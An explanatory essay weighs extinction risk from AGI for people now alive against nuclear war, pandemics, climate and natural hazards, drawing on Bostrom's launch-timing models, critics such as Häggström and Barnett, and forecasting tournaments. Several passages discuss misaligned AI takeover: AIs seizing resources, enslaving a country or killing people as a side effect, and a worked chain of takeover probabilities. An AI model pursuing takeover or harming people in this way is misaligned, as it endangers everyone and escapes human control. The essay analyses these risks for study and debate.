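Everyone could still gain by acting together. Suppose spending $80 billion would cut a 3.7% risk to everyone on Earth by a tenth. If everyone paid $10, each person's risk would fall by 0.37 percentage points, which is a bargain. But if the benefit is proportional to the money spent, someone who paid $10 alone would lower their risk by about one in 2 trillion. A purely selfish person could therefore support a tax that made everyone pay, but refuse to donate. They would also have little reason to spend years campaigning for the tax, unless they had an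 unusually good chance of getting it passed.

The head of a leading AI company or a powerful government is in a different position. If one of their decisions could lower the risk by a whole percentage point, it would improve their own chance of survival as much as the healthier habits would improve the young man's. Even so, selfishness might not make them cautious, because they might also hope that AGI would cure the diseases they expect to die of.

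Saving 8,000 living people in expectation is a strong reason to work on AI safety for anyone who cares about strangers. One reader of the post concluded that AI safety must be a longtermist cause because self-interest isn't enough to motivate it, but that leaves out concern for other people alive today. The author thought AI safety still might not come ahead of every other cause for someone who counts only people now alive, because that also depends on how much good the same effort would do elsewhere. He expected it to come first for someone who valued the long-term future at only two to ten times as much as the present.

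## The case that AGI is a risk worth taking for people now alive

Unlike an asteroid, AGI might cure diseases that will otherwise kill people now alive. Someone who cares only about those people therefore has to weigh the lives AGI might save against the lives it might take. Bostrom (2026) tries to do this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He is best known for arguing that the far future matters enormously, but here he considers only people who already exist and asks when superintelligence should arrive for their sake.

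Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some writers do. A patient with advanced coronary disease could die on the operating table, but without the operation he can expect to live only a few more months. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. Going without it isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

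Decker made a similar remark, but Bostrom also counts the years people would gain or lose. The surgery comparison still favors Bostrom's side too much, because the average person has decades left to live, not months.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the model, people either launch superintelligence today or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

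If *x* is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Even if AGI had a 90% chance of killing everyone, people would live another 140 years on average, more than three times the 40 they can expect now. If AGI extended survivors' average remaining life to only 60 years, the highest risk that wouldn't lower life expectancy would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

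Bostrom also gives a general condition:

*x* < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is a person's yearly chance of dying without AGI, and m1 is the same chance after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before AGI and q1 after it. With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and no difference in quality, the limit is 97% again. If life after AGI is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%, or to 67% in the 60-year case.

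These limits apply to the risk of death rather than the risk of misalignment. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable chance of misalignment might be as high as 100%, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. But a limit of 100% would require the survivors to benefit. If a takeover killed half of humanity and left the rest with the 40 years they would have had anyway, the limit on the chance of a takeover would be 98.6%. It would be lower if some survivors had lives worse than death.

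The limit also assumes that everyone gets the new medicine. If only one person in ten got it, the average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit would fall to 77%.

### How long to wait

People can also launch later. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but other people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of failure starts at p0 and falls by a fixed fraction each year, so that after *t* years it is p(t) = p0 × e^(−rt), where r is the rate of safety progress. Someone alive today can then expect to live for:

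E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p(t)) / m1

The first part is the number of years they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19%. Suppose the risk is now 50%. Waiting a year lowers it by 5 percentage points. It also gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but that only matters if the launch would have succeeded, which has a 50% chance. The expected loss is therefore about 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After about nine years the risk is down to 19%, and the gain and loss from waiting another year are both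 about 2 points.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of risk and progress, including these:

| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
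| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and there is little reason to keep waiting. If it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. The best delay is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. With a 99% risk and no safety progress, the best choice is never to launch, because the risk is above the 97% limit.

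### Impatience, better lives and caution

The calculations so far count a year of life the same whenever it happens. Many people care less about the distant future, which weakens the case for launching early. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years today, and the ordinary 40-year life about 18. The highest acceptable risk, if the choice is between launching now and never launching, then falls from 97% to 44%. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's recommendation changes from launching now to waiting 29 years.

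If life after AGI is twice as good, however, the limit rises to 72% and the 29-year wait disappears. A better life can also reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the good years to begin sooner. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 11.3 years if AGI only makes life longer, but shortens it from 7.7 to 6.7 years if AGI also makes life twice as good.

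People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, and he accounts for this with a mild degree of risk aversion taken from health economics. With the same 3% discount rate and doubled quality of life, the best delay in the last example grows from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is 21%. If the initial 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is 4.4 years, and the risk at launch is 48%.

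Stronger caution would matter more. For someone who valued their remaining life by the square root of its length, 1,400 years would be only about six times as good as 40 years. If they didn't discount future years and had to choose between AGI now and never, they would accept up to an 83% chance of dying from it.

The economist Charles Jones had already compared AI's benefits with the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom describes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has the same chance each year of killing everyone. If that chance were 1%, running the AI for ten years would carry a total risk of about 10%, and forty years about 33%. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, because they would be risking their lives for smaller gains. If the AI also lowers death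 rates, the planner accepts much more risk, because the reward then includes longer lives.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder adds that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make extinction less likely. For example, a developer who refused to launch at a 99% risk might go ahead if a new technique cut the risk to 50%.

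### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety work once AGI exists, followed by a slowdown. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems, but afterward they can test the real one and use it to help with their research.

In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, for instance from 20% to about 10.5%. With the same discounting, quality of life and risk aversion as before, the best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

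If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best choice in the model would often be to hurry. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reach AGI quickly, then pause before launching it. Suppose AGI would normally take twenty years, with a 20% risk that fell by 5% a year during that time. The best plan would be to get there at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch almost nineteen years early.

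He also considers tests that show whether a system is safe. These improve the expected result even when they lengthen the wait, because people can launch early if the system passes and hold back if it fails. The tests only help if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Bostrom says none of this supports a particular policy on its own. A badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or to the military, or it could become permanent. But hurrying is just as hard to control. If a company raced to AGI because it planned to pause there, its competitors might not let it.

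### Whose life expectancy counts

An old person loses more by waiting than a young one does. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with no discounting and no difference in quality of life. Under the timing rule, a 70-year-old with 15 years left should want to launch once the risk reaches 38%, after about two and a half years, while a 20-year-old with 65 years left should wait until it reaches 12%, after about thirteen years.

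Even this understates the difference, because in the model a person's chance of dying is the same every year. If the woman is healthy and lives in a rich country, her annual chance of dying is already about as low as AGI is supposed to make everyone's, so she would lose very little by waiting a decade or two.

The same assumption overstates the harm of waiting for humanity as a whole. A 2.5% yearly chance of dying gives the correct average of 40 more years of life, but most people die old. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of those alive. Under the model, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about eight months. With the real death rate, the first year of waiting would lower the risk by 2 percentage points, and deaths during that year would offset only about 0.6 of those points. Waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about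 7%, which would take roughly ten years.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. People who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch. Someone might object that the old have already had more life. Bostrom answers by imagining two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that lets them live to 50. If there is only one dose, he doesn't think the younger person has a stronger claim to it.

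Some people think that life beyond about 70 adds little. On this view AGI has less to offer, and the young have the most to lose if a launch fails, so the best delay is much longer. Bostrom thinks the view is appealing only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which AGI might prevent. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but we can't infer from it how much anyone would value their nine-hundredth year.

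### Longer lives without AGI

If ordinary medicine could greatly extend life, there would be less reason to hurry. Suppose people now alive have a 20% chance of reaching the same 1,400 years without AGI. Their average remaining life without it would be 312 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 78%. If ordinary medicine were certain to succeed, launching AGI would make sense only if it improved the quality of those years.

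Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay. If ageing slowed by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years for AGI would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. He also models a world where death rates drop to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes available. With a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, and to 14.9 years if the discount rate is also cut to 1.5%.

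A reader complained that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is. The complaint seems fair, since his main results assume no such breakthrough. Others suggested preserving people's brains after death in case later technology could revive them. Bostrom replied that almost nobody signs up for this, even though current methods might work. He agreed that progress in preserving brains or extending life would be a good way to make longer delays to AGI acceptable.

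### A 97% chance of death and the death of 97%

The formula for choosing between launching now and never is also odd because it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies exactly like the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can be read as the expected share of the population that dies.

If a superintelligence killed 97% of people today and gave the rest 1,400 years each, 240 million of 8 billion people would survive. If we count the dead as having no years left, the average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so launching would be the better choice under the formula. A reader who put this case to Bostrom thought most people would find the deal morally reprehensible, and argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think gambling with everyone's lives is worse than the massacre, because the survivors of the massacre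 could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the formula shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. His later models include some of what the formula omits. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. A massacre would also make people's lives extremely unequal, while the gamble has the same result for everyone.

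The reply about inequality has some force. But if a lottery chose the victims, each person would have the same chance of surviving as in the gamble, so an ex ante contractualist would have to treat the lottery and the gamble alike. The distinction between killing and allowing technology to advance is less convincing, because someone has to launch the system, and if it kills everyone, they will have caused those deaths even if they hoped to save lives.

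The reasoning also looks worse if people use it repeatedly. A year's delay costs the lives of about 0.8% of people, so someone who counts only those lives should accept almost a 1% chance of killing everyone to avoid it. If humanity accepted a 1% risk every year, its chance of surviving a century would be:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A defender can answer that humanity has to launch superintelligence successfully only once. Afterwards, death rates would be so low that nobody would have reason to take such a gamble again.

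This works for AGI but not for the principle behind the calculation. Another reader pointed out that earlier generations could have reasoned the same way. For people with 40 years left, a gamble with a 5% chance of living another 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction would have raised their expected remaining life to 70 years. If they had taken it, we would probably never have existed. Someone with a person-affecting view can consistently say that this would have been no loss to us, but most people would be glad our ancestors weren't offered the gamble.

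### What people alive today want

Many people care about things that a calculation of their own life expectancy leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's position abhorrent and criticises Bostrom for considering people's well-being but mostly ignoring their preferences. He thinks ordinary people would find it crazy to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and wouldn't answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He gives no survey evidence for this.

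Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more years to lose, while they might want an earlier one for her sake. He expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. But Häggström cares about unborn people, who have no wishes about the launch that could cancel his. A desire for humanity to continue usually favours caution, unless AGI would prevent other disasters that might end humanity.

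Even a modest concern for future generations can change the best time to launch AGI a lot. One reader tested the timing model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people who want to maximise their own life expectancy should wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32%, which gives them 774 years on average. If they accepted a tenth less, they could wait almost 22 years and launch at half that risk, 16%, and still expect to live for almost 700 years.

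How much people care about humanity's future is uncertain. Most of the Americans surveyed by Coleman and Caviola's team thought extinction would be bad, but didn't make preventing it a top priority. In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than everyone who might ever live. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. The critic is right, and most people's concern probably lies somewhere between those two views.

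Häggström's other main objection is about consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, while a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Bostrom answered a similar criticism from someone else by saying that an analysis can inform a decision no matter who should make it, just as a patient can study the odds before choosing. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result.

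Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Readers may take the paper as a recommendation to hurry, while Bostrom can say he was only working out what follows from one moral view. When another critic predicted that people would use the paper this way, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, but that it might be part of a better, more complex one. The paper's wording does encourage the stronger reading. In one copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls it "clear" that we would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, though in the version posted online he calls this only "plausible".

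### Whether the case for delay needs unusual values

Matthew Barnett, who defends accelerating AI if it comes with adequate safety measures, disputes a common argument for delay, which is that extinction would prevent a huge number of lives. He argues that this isn't enough for a strict utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally. If AIs replaced us and had good lives, those lives would count too. To support delay on utilitarian grounds, someone would have to show that the AIs wouldn't be conscious in a way that matters morally, or that misaligned AI would cause immense suffering. He thinks supporters of delay usually show neither, and instead assume that humans should come first because they are human.

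Barnett thinks the arguments about the long-term future are too uncertain to settle whether utilitarians should support acceleration, while the benefits to people now alive are much clearer. He therefore sees acceleration as morally acceptable, though he doesn't claim that utilitarians should support it. If he is right, the case for delay has to rest on a specific concern for humanity's survival, rather than on concern for existing people or a strictly impartial concern for all future minds.

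One reply is that a misaligned AI might not create good lives. A utilitarian doesn't need to be sure of this to prefer delay. If AI successors had only an even chance of creating as much value as we would, replacement would lose half the value of the future in expectation, and that could easily outweigh the harm of waiting a few years. But Barnett is right that supporters of delay have to argue for such odds.

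The other reply is that caring specifically about humanity isn't unusual. Frick and Finneron-Burns both defend it, and many people who have never heard of utilitarianism would agree. Barnett can still call this a preference for our own species, but that is hardly a reason to ignore what most people want.

The benefits to existing people depend on the size of the risk. One supporter of acceleration argues that anyone who blocks a cure for cancer harms the patients who then die, but admits that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. A cancer drug usually endangers mainly the patients who take it, but a failed launch of superintelligence could also kill people who were healthy and never wanted a cure.

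### When counting only deaths favours AGI

Suppose an engineered virus and a launch of superintelligence each have a 10% chance of killing everyone. The virus lowers average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 36, while the launch, on Bostrom's assumptions, raises it to 1,260. Someone who counts only what existing people gain and lose should want to stop the virus and allow the launch.

So the premise that all deaths are equal can justify treating AGI differently from other hazards, in favour of building it. This argument gives Decker's conclusion the support it needs, but it depends on its assumptions. A 3% discount rate already lowered the highest acceptable risk to 44%.

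Bostrom's figures also make safety work more valuable. If a launch has a 20% risk of killing everyone, cutting that to 19% would add 14 years to each person's life expectancy. Without AGI, cutting the risk from a virus by one percentage point would add only 0.4 years. But if the launch will happen anyway, anyone who dies before it loses an 80% chance of another 1,400 years, so the same cut in the virus's risk would add about 11 years. A person who expects AGI to bring enormous benefits therefore has a strong reason to oppose a permanent ban, and almost as strong a reason to worry about anything that could kill them before it arrives.

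## How likely each cause is, and how many it would kill

Estimates of how likely each hazard is to kill people rest on three kinds of evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date eruptions, so they can estimate how often natural hazards have struck in the past. There has never been a full-scale nuclear war, but scientists can model the smoke and failed harvests that would follow one. For engineered viruses and AGI, most estimates are the judgement of informed people. ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews all of these hazards and says that people who study human extinction have no similar cases to learn from and "must fumble in the dark".

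### Asteroids and volcanoes

Earth has had five mass extinctions in the last 500 million years, each of which killed more than three-quarters of species. Enormous floods of lava probably played a large part in three of them. Such floods happen about once every 20 to 30 million years, so the chance of one starting in a given century is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 300,000.

The leading explanation for the most recent mass extinction, which killed the dinosaurs, is the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres wide. Some scholars think a few human populations would survive a similar impact. Astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids more than one kilometre wide, and the chance that any asteroid above that size hits Earth in the next century is about 1 in 120,000. Such an asteroid would most likely be much less than ten kilometres wide.

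The risk from supervolcanoes is harder to estimate. Eruptions as large as Toba's, 74,000 years ago, may happen as often as once in 60,000 years or as rarely as once in 6 million. Scientists once thought Toba nearly wiped out humanity, but newer evidence makes this unlikely, and volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could kill everyone.

The survival of the genus *Homo* can be used to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including any that nobody has thought of. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites work by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that used this method to put the risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. The genus is roughly two million years old. At a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000, it would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting that long, and at a higher risk the chance would have been even smaller. Over a century the limit comes to about 1 in 8,700,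 and the true risk could be far lower.

The researcher Seth Baum objects that modern civilisation has weaknesses our ancestors didn't, such as its dependence on power grids and long supply chains. These weaknesses are a good reason to expect more deaths from a large eruption today, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, because people lived without power grids for almost all of those two million years.

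We can learn very little about newer dangers from the same method. People have survived about 80 years with nuclear weapons, which by the same standard only rules out a yearly extinction risk above about 3%. We have no record of survival for AGI.

Natural risks are also steady. RAND (2024) assessed six global hazards for the American government, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. It expects the total risk to keep rising over the coming decade, but not the risk from asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes.

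### Climate change and nuclear war

Most of the evidence on climate change comes from physical models. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely cause 2.5 to 4°C of warming. This range is narrower than it was a few years ago, which makes the most extreme outcomes less likely, but some remain possible. In one model, very high carbon dioxide concentrations break up a common type of cloud and add another 8°C, though this result is very uncertain.

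Toby Ord and William MacAskill conclude that climate change is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly. Luke Kemp and colleagues reply that the worst cases are "dangerously unexplored" and that warming could make other threats worse. Both claims could be true. Climate change could kill a great many people through famine, heat and disease without coming close to killing everyone.

Estimates of the death toll from nuclear war also come from models, and these estimates differ. Most of the deaths would come from nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that one team expects a war between the United States and Russia to kill over 5 billion people, and one between India and Pakistan to kill over 2 billion. Another team expects the fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely, and so expects a milder famine.

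Even the higher figure would leave about 3 billion people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but that the survivors would struggle to deal with any other threat. The dispute over soot therefore matters much more for a person's chance of surviving a war than for the risk of extinction.

We can't use a physical model to estimate how likely a war is. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, the median nuclear expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two, put the chance at 1%.

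### Natural and engineered pandemics

Natural pandemics have the best historical record of any hazard that kills on this scale. The influenza of 1918 is one example, and diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas killed perhaps 90% of the people there. Williams reports that forecasters using this history most often put the chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most then chose a lower figure because of vaccines, antibiotics and better hygiene.

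To cause extinction, a natural disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how that could happen, though a disease might wipe out a population that another disaster had already weakened.

Engineered pathogens have no comparable record. Biotechnology is getting cheaper and easier to use, so small groups might eventually be able to do what only states could do before. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria, which immune systems might fail to recognise. But many forecasters thought states and terrorists would have little use for a weapon they couldn't aim.

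Experts disagree widely about the risk from engineered biology. Snyder-Beattie and a co-author call the chance that it causes extinction extremely low, while Ord put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at 1 in 30 over a century.

### Ord's estimates and the 2022 tournament

The best-known estimates are still those in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from misaligned AI, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 6 from all causes combined. These estimates include catastrophes short of extinction, which makes a large difference for AI because a takeover might leave people alive.

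In 2024 Ord reviewed his figures without replacing them. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For pandemics and AI he saw changes in both directions. One hopeful sign, he said, was that the leading AI systems were language models, which don't inherently pursue goals in the world. Companies have since turned these models into agents that do pursue such goals.

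The most thorough attempt to compare hazards was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers recruited the experts through advertisements and by contacting existential-risk organisations, university departments and laboratories. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so more of the experts were probably already worried.

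According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say, and gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

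The next table shows the superforecasters' median estimates by cause, as Hadshar reports them, beside Ord's figures. The usual thresholds apply, with a tenth of humanity killed for a catastrophe and 5,000 survivors for extinction. The fourth column divides the third by the second to give a rough idea of how often a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophes | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century |
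|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% | 0.1% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 10% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% | 0.01% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The AI experts gave much higher figures for AI, 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. The nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, and the biology experts put extinction from pathogens at 1%, though only seven biology experts answered. The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

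### Why the two groups didn't converge

The tournament's organisers hoped that discussion would narrow the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had changed the other's views much. Some participants blamed the format, in which large teams of mostly anonymous people exchanged written comments. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

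Sceptics argued that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them. They also expected people to defend themselves. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, or that several AIs might fight each other for resources and kill people as a side effect.

There are two reasons to lean towards the lower numbers. First, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pathogens, which suggests that some of the gap reflects a general tendency to expect disaster. Second, the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risks. Among the AI experts, the top fifth by this measure had a median of 0.24% for extinction by AI, compared with 3% for the whole group. But that top fifth was only five people, and being good at predicting other people's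 answers may not make someone good at predicting what AI will do.

A reader of the announcement pointed out that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which had done well in a separate forecasting contest, estimated a higher risk from AI than the average superforecaster did. The post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* concludes that none of the combined forecasts look reliable, because nobody knows whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to distant, unlikely events.

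Individuals also disagreed far more than the medians show. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest. The general public's answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. The median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who gave percentages, but about 1 in 30 million among people who gave odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. The experts and superforecasters were probably less affected by this because they had thought about the subject before, but the organisers hadn't tested it.

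### How the tournament's AI forecasts fared

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. But both groups expected too little progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* says that language models did far better than forecasters expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters' predictions were further off than experts'. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses machine-written summaries, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, while experts had given 24.6%.

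This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction from AI, but a weaker one than one might expect. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The second question didn't specify that AI caused the extinction, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable. Still, most of the gap remained when both groups assumed that AGI was coming, so they mainly disagreed about what would happen afterwards, which test scores can't settle.

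Some newer surveys give higher figures, but they cover only AI and include outcomes in which people survive. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad, depending on the wording of the question. The leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed in February 2026 gave a median of 25%. Neither survey shows whether respondents would also have given high figures for nuclear war or pandemics, so the 2022 tournament is still more useful for comparing causes, even though its AI figures are badly outdated.

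### Estimates close to zero

Vasco Grilo once deferred to Ord's estimates but now thinks they are far too high. He puts the annual chance of human extinction at about 1 in 170 billion from nuclear war and about 1 in 30 trillion from volcanoes. Ord's figure for nuclear war is about 840,000 times higher, though Ord also counts catastrophes that leave survivors.

For one of his estimates, Grilo takes the years between 1400 and 2000 in which war killed the largest share of the world's population, fits a curve to those shares, and extends it to a year in which war kills everyone. Using the 33 deadliest years, he gets a chance of about 1 in 6 billion a year. He also notes that the worst nuclear winter in the main models would put only about 1% as much soot into the upper atmosphere as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did.

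A critic objected that such tiny numbers require extreme confidence in the model. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Grilo's method is badly wrong and the true risk is one in a million a year, that possibility alone contributes an annual risk of one in a billion, about 170 times his estimate. Grilo replied that a model deserves less weight if its predictions conflict with history. By analogy, he said, nobody would give a person a one in a million chance of growing as tall as the distance to the Sun just because humans have existed for only a million years.

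Height is a poor comparison for war because it depends on biology that hardly changes, while nearly all of Grilo's data on war come from before nuclear weapons existed. He may well be right that nuclear war is very unlikely to kill everyone, as ÓhÉigeartaigh's review also suggests, but the history of war can't support a figure as precise as 1 in 170 billion.

A related argument applies to every cause, including AI. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction per decade. Because humans are more numerous and adaptable than most mammals, one person who makes this argument puts the total risk over the next ten years at about 1 in 10 million. He thinks we are unlikely to die out in the ways mammals usually do, through climate change or competition from other species. But a superintelligence would be a new and very capable competitor,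 so someone who worries about AGI can accept his claims about mammals and still deny that the past is a guide.

### Whether investment makes AI different

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the money going into AI with the lack of investment in deadlier viruses. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that no private companies are racing to build ever larger nuclear weapons. Soares thinks this difference in investment sets AI apart from other hazards. He thinks nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics would at most be global catastrophes, short of extinction. A pandemic designed to kill everyone might be easier to create than AGI, he says, but most routes to extinction other than AI require something strange, such as a rich and competent death cult that keeps its plans secret. Extinction by AI, in his view, is the default outcome if the companies building it succeed.

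Investment makes AGI more likely to arrive, but a person's chance of dying from it also depends on what happens afterwards. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the estimated risk depends on the probability given to each step. Suppose investment makes superintelligence 95% likely this century. One person thinks it would have a 10% chance of trying to take over, a 20% chance of succeeding if it tries, and a 25% chance of killing everyone if it succeeds. Another puts those chances at 90%, 90% and 95%. Multiplied together, the first person's estimates give about a 0.5% chance that superintelligence arrives this century and kills everyone by taking over, and the second person's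 give about 73%.

- First person: 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 ≈ 0.5%
- Second person: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 73%

Both accept everything Soares says about investment. If superintelligence were half as likely, both their totals would halve and would still differ by a factor of about 150.

The person whose question prompted Soares's argument made a similar point. He thought most AGIs would have ordinary goals, such as making money from a steel factory. Such an AI might seize a mine or enslave a country, but killing everyone would be its most expensive and dangerous option. He concluded that AGI is a bigger hazard than biological weapons, but not by as much as Soares implied. His example is less reassuring than he intended, because an AI that can enslave a country could probably also kill its people.

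Investment can also be reversed. Governments spent heavily on nuclear weapons during the Cold War and had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s. By 2023 they had about 12,500. But the reduction took decades, and nuclear weapons never earned anyone the profits that AI companies hope for.

### RAND's attempt to describe extinction by AI

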